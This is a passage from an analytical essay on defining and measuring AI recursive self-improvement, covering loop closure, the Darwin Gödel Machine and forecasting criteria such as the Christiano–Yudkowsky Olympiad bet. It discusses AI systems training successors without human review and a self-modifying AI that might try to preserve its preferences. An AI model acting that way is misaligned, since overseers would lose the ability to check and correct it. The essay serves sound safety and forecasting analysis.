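Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who validates an improvement, which they call "loop closure". With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as in AI-assisted coding. With a human on the loop, an automatic check, such as a test suite, scores the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers they survey describe systems with a human on the loop.

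A-Evolve-Training is the published system that came closest to a closed loop. It ran all of the post-training for a 30-billion-parameter model, the stage that follows initial training on general text. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep, with no person involved. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came 8th of roughly 4,000. But people had set the objective and the limits of the search. Loop closure concerns who checks the changes, so a loop can be closed even when people chose the goal.

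Some sceptics care most about who chooses the goals. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) accepts that models write code, generate training data and help to evaluate their successors, but he calls this AI-assisted development because people select the objectives and curate the data.

Published definitions differ just as widely. The *Technical primer* of November 2026, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reserves the term RSI for full automation, in which "no human intervention is needed". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies it even where people do almost all the work. Every leading AI company is already engaged in RSI by Forethought's definition, but none is by the AI Security Institute's.

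### What counts as better

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". Whether the same work counts as an improvement can therefore depend on the evaluator. In ResearchArena, one of the studies they review, AI agents did research and wrote papers about it. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the code and data, and a further check by people, showed that these scores were too high.

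Evaluators also differ in how easily a system can fool them. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, a test suite can miss errors, an AI judge is limited by its own competence, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the weakest signal. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the amount of change rise again.

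Most published loops rely on strong evaluators. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of 45 surveyed systems improved against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or a numerical target. Such systems are good evidence that AI can improve itself on tasks a computer can mark, but much weaker evidence about choosing which research problem to work on, because a computer can't mark that choice.

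The survey's central distinction also depends on the evaluator. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In "open-ended" RSI, it also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement, and nothing external stays fixed. If Claude designed all its successors without help, but a fixed set of tests determined which ones were kept, the process would count as bounded, even though it might be neither safe nor slow.

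### When improvement is recursive

Suppose a program can speed up other programs, and somebody runs it on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second time, and then get no faster. The program has improved itself, but it has not become any better at finding improvements. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term RSI, reserved it for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its ability at ordinary tasks.

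Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, tried to make recursion something people can check in a real system. They use "MetaAI" as a working name for a pattern in which people build the first system and AI then expands on it. They call the process recursive self-design, which they treat as narrower than RSI, and set four criteria for it:

1. Inspectable target system: there is an AI system whose architecture, tools, workflow, prompts, memory or code can be inspected and modified.
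2. Meta-level modifier: an AI-driven process proposes the changes, rather than chance or a human programmer.
3. Feedback-directed selection: results on an external task influence which changed versions survive.
4. Recursive continuation: the surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

They separate this from ordinary optimisation with two equations. In ordinary optimisation,

D(t+1) = D(t) and x(t+1) = Ω(x(t); D(t)).

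Here D is the space of possible designs, which never changes, and Ω is a search procedure that moves from one setting x to a better one inside it. In recursive self-design,

S(t+1) = Ψ(S(t), R(t), C(t)),

where S is the current agent, R is its test results and C stands for constraints such as human oversight. The agent is now an input to the step that produces the next agent. However, Ψ has no time index, so the overall procedure can stay the same from start to finish. The recursive continuation criterion is similarly lenient. A surviving version only has to serve as a starting point, and need not be any better at making improvements than its parent was.

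The Darwin Gödel Machine, their main example, shows how to test for the stronger property. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin version tests changes by running them instead of requiring a proof. It began as a coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout. In each round, an agent from an archive read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a change and edited its own code to produce a child. If the child ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive and could become a parent.

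After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The original agent had solved 20%. Its descendants gained abilities such as opening only the relevant lines of a file, and writing several candidate fixes and ranking them.

The developers also ran a version in which a fixed agent designed all the others, so the designer never improved. Its best agent reached 39% on SWE-bench. So about 19 of the 30 points gained by the full system came without any improvement in the designer, and about 11 depended on recursion. The split was similar on a 50-task version of Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, where the score rose from 14% to 28% with the fixed designer and to 38% with the full system.

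Such comparisons are valuable because most systems would fail them. In almost all the systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* covers, the program that makes the improvements stays fixed, so "nothing improves the loop".

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, starts from the same idea. The institute describes RSI as a process with two parts. First, an AI system gains the ability to change its own architecture, code or training enough to become "meaningfully more capable". Then the improved version makes further improvements. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, discusses the difference between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. The institute's definition implies that an AI that helps to build a better model is still doing routine development until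 the better model starts work on the next improvement.

### How large the gain must be

"Meaningfully" has no numerical definition. When the institute announced the project in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), it acknowledged that there was no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

A number alone would not help much, because the size of a gain depends on the test. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot test, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. The amount of computing power used also matters. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to get better answers by using more of it. The best gained 7.1 points but needed about 20 times as much computing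 power.

The size of an improvement is also separate from whether it is recursive. *Levels of AI self improvement* presents a model in which even non-recursive improvements, made at many levels from hardware to the organisation of several AIs, could add up to a mild form of superintelligence. Conversely, the gains from a perfectly recursive loop can fade out, as in the objection to Good's fourth step. Whether they do is a question about pace, which a definition cannot answer.

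### Five hard cases

A self-play program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to suggest algorithms. Automatic tests score them, and the better ones are used to start the next round. Google applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026).

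Li and colleagues scored the Darwin Gödel Machine and ShinkaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve, which works in much the same way as ShinkaEvolve. In most of the cases, what improves is clear from the survey's discussion. The remaining entries come from applying the definitions.

| Case | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play game program | Weights; closed loop during training | Fails: a fixed training rule makes the changes | No: architecture, code and training process stay the same |
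| AlphaEvolve | Research process; human on the loop | Partly: it improves programs, and its own search engine is not the main target | Yes, if the better Gemini then finds further savings |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness; human on the loop | Meets all four criteria | Yes for the agent, no for the model inside it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Research process; human in the loop | Partly: AI helped a human team to make changes | Yes, if "itself" covers successive versions and the finished model helps with the next |
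| Company where AI writes most code | Research process; human in the loop | Partly: AI proposes many changes and staff decide which to keep | Yes, if staff may be part of the loop |

None of the five is open-ended RSI in the survey's sense, because none of the AI systems rewrites its own standard of success without an external check. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the only full pass under Li and colleagues' criteria, yet it is probably the least alarming case apart from the game program. It improved the tools around an old model on two coding tests. The company in the last row does worst on human involvement, but has far more influence on how capable the next frontier model will be. (It is hardly a rare case, either. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that OpenAI's president claimed in April 2026 that its models wrote or co-wrote about as much of its code as Claude did of Anthropic's.)

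As with the chess criterion, a system can pass in full and still provide little evidence about the larger question, which here is the risk. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted evidence that recursive self-design can work at all, and they call their result bounded.

Self-play is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks recursion is what matters most. Each gain helps produce the next, since a stronger player generates better games to learn from, but AlphaZero became better only at playing games, not at designing the programs that play them. In systems such as Absolute Zero, a single language model now does something similar with harder material, setting itself problems and learning by solving them. If those problems were in AI research, this kind of loop would look much more like the one Good described.

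The Huxiu article proposes a stricter standard than any in the table. To count as full RSI, an AI must identify its own shortcomings, propose improvements, carry them out, pass an independent evaluation, and depend less on people with every round. The article concludes that all public cases are only partial or weak RSI.

### Whether there is a "self"

When Claude writes code that helps train a later model, the Claude that wrote the code does not improve, because its weights don't change. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is supposed to be, and suggests that defining a system's boundaries makes it clearer what the system can do. If what improves is a different model, or a company with a thousand employees, "self-improvement" seems the wrong name.

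Several definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) don't require a system to improve itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes RSI as an AI system creating "another, better AI system", which then creates an even better one. The forum post *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* imagines two AIs that never modify themselves but keep modifying each other. Both get better, and each gain helps produce the next. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute went further and described recursive improvement spread across many separate systems, in deliberate contrast to a single agent rewriting itself.

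Much of the risk from the loop is also the same whether a model upgrades itself or trains a replacement. The AI Security Institute warns that automated research could raise AI capabilities faster than people can measure them or develop safeguards, and this could happen in either case. The scientists who proposed a red line in 2024 seem to have taken this into account. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), their proposal would require people to approve, and take part in, any work by which an AI improves "itself or other AI systems".

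This reply works for the speed of progress, but less well for the goals of the resulting systems. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen reserves the term for what Yudkowsky meant by it in 2008, an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Lermen argues that such an AI would probably understand how its own preferences work and could try to preserve them. Today's models have no special insight into their own weights, so a model that trains a successor faces the same alignment problem as human developers, and each generation may drift further from the original goals. A criterion about whether goals survive from one version to the next therefore needs the word "self", even though a criterion about speed can drop it.

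Salvaggio also doubts that the loop would work. Agents that work together are often copies of one model, and he compares a loop with no fresh input to a microphone placed next to its own speaker. He points to an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they failed to use feedback or abandon approaches that were obviously not working. This is useful evidence about how capable research agents are, but whether a loop needs a self does not depend on how well they perform.

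The definition still has to specify what the "self" includes. If it includes a company's staff, then software firms that use their own products have been improving themselves for decades, but if it includes only a model's weights, even the Darwin Gödel Machine does not qualify.

### What two people must agree on first

Of the five choices, only the size of the gain is a number, and it can wait. The other four cannot, because each can reverse a verdict in the table by itself:

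1. What belongs to the system, and which part of it has to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes if the system is the agent's code and fails if it is the model.
2. What people may still do. GPT-5.3-Codex fails if a human team may not direct the work.
3. What counts as better, and at what. A self-play program improves enormously at its game and not at all at AI research.
4. What would show that one gain helped to produce the next. A faster training run for Gemini is an ordinary saving unless the resulting model contributes something that the old one could not.

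The two readers who disagreed about Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research might agree that the system is Claude together with its harness, that staff may choose the goals but not write code or design experiments, and that "better" means finishing a fixed set of research tasks in less time. To test whether one gain leads to the next, they could use the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison, giving the same improvement work to last year's Claude and seeing how much of the gain disappears. They would then need to ask Anthropic for a different figure, because the 26% covers work that staff supervise and correct.

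## How to write a criterion that can be settled later

Two people who agree on what "improving itself" means can still quarrel over whether it has happened, because a definition leaves open when to look, where to look and whose word to take. People who run forecasting contests have had to deal with this, since they cannot score a forecast until somebody has ruled on it. A question that they can score has seven parts:

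1. Event: what has to happen, and to which system.
2. Measure: the quantity or record in which the event will show up.
3. Number: how much of it is enough.
4. Date: the first and last day that count.
5. Source: the publication or data that people will consult.
6. Judge: who reads the source and rules.
7. Fallback rule: what happens if the source disappears or the case is unclear.

You can find most of the gaps in a criterion with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who can see the whole future, including the inside of every company's computers, but can't read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will AI do most AI research by 2028?" fails because "most" could refer to hours, tasks or money. An example that passes is "Will Anthropic publish, before 1 January 2028, a figure of at least 50% for the share of its AI research that Claude leads?"

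The test covers only the first four parts. A question about events inside a company can be clear and still never be answered, because real judges see far less than a clairvoyant does. So a question also needs a source, a judge and a fallback rule.

### Questions from Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold is a website where anyone can write a question and other users bet play money on the answer. The question's author usually decides which answer was correct. In *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, Nathan Helm-Burger asked whether GPT-5 could improve itself "with a minimal amount of prompt engineering / scaffolding". He got the hardest part right by requiring later steps to be "demonstrably better at making further improvements than the earlier steps", which is recursion in the strict sense, and by excluding gains that soon levelled off. But even someone who could see the future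 would have needed to ask how much scaffolding is minimal and which test the improvements should show up on.

One trader, Noa Nabeshima, asked how much computing power the improvements could use. Helm-Burger first said that a gain should take less computing power than it would in ordinary training. When Nabeshima pressed him for a percentage of GPT-5's training compute, he set a cap of 3%, because he thought anything larger would be too hard to measure. He later expected that a full-sized step would need 50% to 100%, but he didn't change the cap. He also widened the question to include other AI systems, but withdrew that change after traders objected that he held about 98% of the "yes" shares.

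The market price was also a poor guide to what Helm-Burger believed. In *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, he explained that he had made the Manifold version harder to satisfy so that the probability would be more balanced. He was about 95% confident that GPT-5 would meet an easier version, at least for a few rounds of improvement, so a "no" on Manifold would not have proved him wrong.

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires a system to find changes to its own "training, architecture, or inference pipeline", make them, and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark, three times in a row without human intervention. The 5% could be relative or in percentage points, and a rise from 20% to 21% of problems solved would meet only the relative threshold. The Darwin Gödel Machine may already qualify, depending on whether its tools count as part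 of its "inference pipeline". The result must also be "independently verified", but nobody is assigned to verify it.

Some questions avoid these problems by leaving the decision to a company. Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts without betting, has one about the self-improvement levels in OpenAI's safety policy. In October 2025, the forecasts in Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) were December 2028 for "High" and September 2031 for "Critical". Such a question is easy to settle, but forecasters are predicting when OpenAI will report that a system has reached a level. If OpenAI built such a system and didn't report it, the question would be treated as though the level had not been reached.

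A company can also rewrite its risk levels. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* guards against this by using the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023. This was sensible, because OpenAI issued a new version of the policy in April 2025.

The Manifold market *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* takes its wording from a prediction for 2025 by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews. "Major progress" is so vague that even someone who knew everything that would happen couldn't say whether the prediction had come true. The market's creator therefore decided that the answer would be whatever Toews said when he graded his own predictions. This rule makes the question clear, but the question is now about Toews's verdict rather than progress in AI. Traders at one point put the chance of a yes at 74%.

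### What Christiano and Yudkowsky could not bet on

People who argue about AI risk often ask whether AI "takeoff", its change from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, will be slow or fast. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for a takeoff are "generally ambiguous". In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a sharper criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At today's 3% to 4%, doubling takes roughly 20 years.

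The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until it was nearly powerful enough to transform it. A commenter answered with arithmetic. Suppose AI can do any work people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so the total had already almost doubled, from 1.01 to 2. A little growth in human output would complete that four-year doubling, and takeoff would count as slow.

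The answer changes if AI output grows faster. If it rises tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 1/8 the size of the rest of the economy, since the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. AI would have added only about 12% to the economy over the four years before that, so takeoff would count as fast.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this definition on a chat server. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but he thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulation would stop earlier systems from changing the economy much. He said that designing a vaccine already takes a day and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy.

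Christiano also suggested an event much closer to self-improvement, the point at which AI makes people and AI together "2x as good at further AI progress". Yudkowsky in effect applied a clairvoyance test. He asked whether it would count if an old-fashioned algorithm helped lay out a chip, and researchers used that chip to write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano settled on overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and accepted that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from ever doubling.

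Yudkowsky still wanted to know what the Y-axis would even be on a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how much the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve with a fixed amount of resources. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool" to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people like Christiano. They considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, with Christiano winning if it rose smoothly and Yudkowsky if it jumped, but they had no way to measure how jumpy it was. They also considered betting on whether there would be a year of 10% world economic growth before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, but he saw that the bet was no use to Yudkowsky, because "you don't get to win until doom". Both men expected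 the next few years to follow existing trends, so their very different theories made nearly the same forecasts for that period.

Without a bet, each new result was open to interpretation. In a later conversation with Paul Christiano that November, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from very little play, would be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" if it was real. But Christiano had made no forecast about Atari games that anyone could check.

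### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one real disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best school pupils. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4%, but moved to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) specified that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad had to reach gold under the usual time limits in any of the years 2022 to 2025. He separately gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra. He would rather have chosen the hardest problem after seeing the problems, but thought it better to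 commit to a procedure.

Christiano also recorded how the result would change his mind. If an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, and each doubling is worth one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano would need about eight such wins to make up for one loss.

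Even these careful terms left room for dispute. Manifold's market based on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged success, so Yudkowsky could in principle have settled it in his own favour. In early 2025 traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper. One thought it could, because Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist "by end of 2025". Another cited the words "built before the IMO" and bet 10,000 in play money on no. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted.

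Shortly before that contest he added a long list of clarifications. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, without partial credit. It could write many proofs but had to submit one, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He admitted that "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" were different events, and said he would have given the looser one about a 10% chance. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed a win on the looser reading, then "we just weren't predicting the same event".

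That situation never arose. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Christiano confirmed the result, and Manifold settled the market that December.

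Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up. His rule for identifying the hardest problem had already mattered in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6. That year problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under his rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. Anyone choosing the hardest problem afterwards could easily have chosen problem 6.

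Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about what AI could do. On an American team coach's difficulty scale, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. In May, an AI had already solved a problem rated 30. This is a fair point about July 2025, but the bet tested what two people had expected in 2021. Most of the evidence had come in gradually since then, and Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. What the result means for takeoff is less clear. One reader commented that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

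### Making someone else's prediction checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company did not explain how anyone would recognise it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make the prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

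He started with the event. From descriptions by Anthropic's chief executive, he inferred that powerful AI could do three things:

- fully or almost fully automate AI research, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers;
- do the same for the remote scientific work of almost any single company in most relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

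He then read "early 2027" generously, as lasting until the start of July 2027, and counted the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by then. Anthropic's wording had ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%. His own estimate was about 6%.

He did not want to wait until 2027, so he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March of that year, compressing the timeline of the well-known scenario *AI 2027* to fit.

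| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would imply |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |

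Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. He wrote down what he would conclude in each case. If the June milestone was reached, for instance, he would raise his probability of full automation of AI research by early 2027 to about 20%. If progress matched his own forecast, he thought Anthropic should admit it had been wrong.

This is much better than "powerful AI", but the timeline lacks a source and a judge. Greenblatt warned that it might be hard to settle how much engineers had sped up, and it has been. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, which would put the company well ahead of the timeline, but the company thought the estimate was too high.

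Revenue is much easier to check. Greenblatt expected AI company revenue of around $100 billion a year by May 2027, though he didn't make clear whether he meant one company or several. The writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd could also mark his own forecast wrong, because he had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and models reached 94% by September.

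### Asking what a result would mean before it arrives

Greenblatt's planned updates have the form "if X happens, I will believe Y". In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) put such questions to 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main event was a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Forecasters gave the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

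Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If it had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and the event would require that much growth in two years. The hard part is deciding when two very different models perform equally well. METR left this to an imaginary panel of experts, who would compare the models' economic value.

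The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked for the same probability assuming that, by 2027, AI would outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The experts and superforecasters would have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it. They disagreed about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the group of experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

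The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences of faster AI research when they agreed about its pace. The study also covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume a tenfold acceleration. The exact figures don't mean much, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have read the definitions differently. But the study did find that success on month-long projects might lead the two groups to agree on the pace of AI research, and that results on RE-Bench would not.

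### Choosing what to ask

A question that is easy to settle is often not the one people care about. Anyone can check whether an AI won an Olympiad medal, but a medal is only distantly related to AI research. A doubling in the speed of the whole field is much closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky cared about, but they could not agree on how to measure it. Conditional questions, such as "If X happens, how likely is Y?", help by joining the two kinds. X can be an early event that is easy to check, and Y can be the outcome people care about. People then say what they think X would mean before it happens. If X doesn't happen, nobody scores the forecast of Y.

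Using several criteria keeps one badly chosen measure from deciding the outcome by itself. The two sides of a dispute might agree, for example, that meeting three out of five criteria is enough. The five should draw on different sources, since five figures from one company may all rise for the same reason.

The best questions for two people are those on which their probabilities are far apart. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave an event probabilities of 8% and 16%, so they could learn much only if it happened. If one person gives an event 20% and the other gives it 80%, then whether or not it happens, one of them will have given the actual outcome four times the probability the other did, which is two bits of evidence in that person's favor.

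To find such questions, each person can privately list events that would surprise the other and give each event a probability. They then exchange lists, add their own probabilities, and keep the events where their probabilities differ most and that will be settled soonest. Each should contribute half of the final set. Christiano thought the Olympiad had counted against him partly because Yudkowsky had picked it as their biggest disagreement, in a field where Christiano's first guess was far too low.

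### From a slogan to a question

Almost every word in the claim "AI will be improving itself by 2028" fails the clairvoyance test, and by the loosest definitions the claim was already true in 2026.

A second draft can borrow wording from Anthropic: "By 31 December 2028 an AI system will be capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor." This wording rules out human help. But an AI system could have the ability without anyone ever testing it. The successor could also be a toy model, or worse than the system that built it.

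A third draft requires something to happen: "By 31 December 2028 an AI system will have trained a successor that is better than itself at AI research, and no person will have written code, chosen data or chosen experiments during the work." "Better" still has no measure. An AI could also meet this criterion by doing little more than running a training recipe that staff had finished the week before. Adding a comparison like the one used for the Darwin Gödel Machine would prevent this. Staff would train a second model from their own latest recipe, and the AI's successor would have to beat that model too.

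| Part | Final draft |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trains a successor after one written instruction. From then on, no person writes or edits code, data or plans, or chooses between them. People may replace broken hardware or end the run. |
| Measure | Tasks solved out of 100 secret AI research tasks, averaged over five attempts. Each task would take a skilled researcher at least a day. All models get the same tools and time. |
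| Number | The successor solves at least 10 more tasks than its parent, and at least 10 more than a model that staff train from their own latest recipe with the same computing power. The successor's training uses at least a tenth of the parent's training compute. |
| Date | The instruction comes on or after 1 January 2027, and training ends by midnight UTC on 31 December 2028. Evidence must arrive by 30 June 2029. |
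| Source | The company's full logs, and the judges' own tests of the three models. |
| Judge | Three people: each side names one now, and those two name the third. The majority decides. |
| Fallback rule | If the parent solves more than 80 tasks, the judges use a harder set, which they sealed on the same day as the first. If a company claims success but withholds logs or models, the question is undecided. If no company claims it, the answer is no. Any human action that the wording does not cover counts as help. |

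The margin of 10 allows for luck. A model with an even chance on each task would typically score about 5 tasks above or below 50 on a single attempt. Averaging over five attempts reduces this variation to about 2.2 tasks. The averages of two equally capable models would typically differ by about 3.2 tasks, so a lead of 10 is about three times what chance would usually produce.

To settle the question, the company has to hand over its logs and pay for a second training run. The answer may well be "undecided," so the disputants should pair the question with one that is easier to settle, such as whether one of the three companies will publicly report that a model has trained its successor without human work. They could then use both questions to score the forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that this is more than 60% likely by the end of 2028.

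Suppose that in March 2028 a company gives its model an instruction and a budget, and seven weeks later the model delivers a successor. The judges find no human contribution in the logs, and the average scores are 46 for the parent, 49 for the staff's model and 63 for the successor, so the answer is yes.

In another future, AI leads 95% of the research at all three companies by late 2028, and progress is three times as fast as in 2026. But staff still meet every Monday to choose the next experiments, and no company claims to have done without them. The answer is therefore no, which will seem absurd to anyone who was worried mainly about speed. They would have needed a second question about the pace of progress.

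The borderline case begins in October 2028. Twenty days into a run, training becomes unstable. The AI finds two possible repairs and asks the engineer on duty which to use. She replies, "The second." The successor finishes 14 tasks ahead of both other models. One side protests that the AI did all the work and would have managed without her. That may be true, but the judges don't have to decide whether it is. She chose between two repairs, so the result doesn't count as the AI improving itself. It would have counted if she had replied, "Decide for yourself."

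## Criteria based on what AI can do and how much of the work it does

Anyone writing a criterion has to choose between measuring what AI can do and measuring how much of the work it does. AI meets an ability criterion by passing a test of research skill, and a share-of-work criterion by doing a stated part of the research at a real company. AI can meet one without meeting the other. A company may have a model that is able to do most of its research and still give the work to people, perhaps because it doesn't trust the model yet. Another company may hand most of its research to a model that does it badly.

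Ability tests can give earlier warning, because outsiders can test a model before any company relies on it. The share of the work that AI does is closer to what most people want to know, but the companies hold the evidence.

### RE-Bench and TasteVal

RE-Bench is a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a small routine run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Wijk and colleagues (2024) built it at METR and gave the same problems to people and AI agents. Each problem comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, while METR's own strong solution scores 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the strong solution.

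In 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher on RE-Bench depended on the time limit. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The claim "AI beats human experts on RE-Bench" therefore can't be judged true or false unless it states a time limit.

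RE-Bench scores depend on both having good ideas and coding them quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the quality of the ideas separately. In their eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. They recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, a much harder standard than the average expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt, meaning roughly that it got equally far with 43% of the compute. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate they matched the best experts around early summer.

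A ratio like this is especially useful as a criterion because it has no maximum. A model can be 10 or 100 times as efficient as the best expert, whereas a test score can't go above 100%. But eight tasks is a small sample, and someone still had to choose each task and decide what counted as progress on it.

### Time horizons

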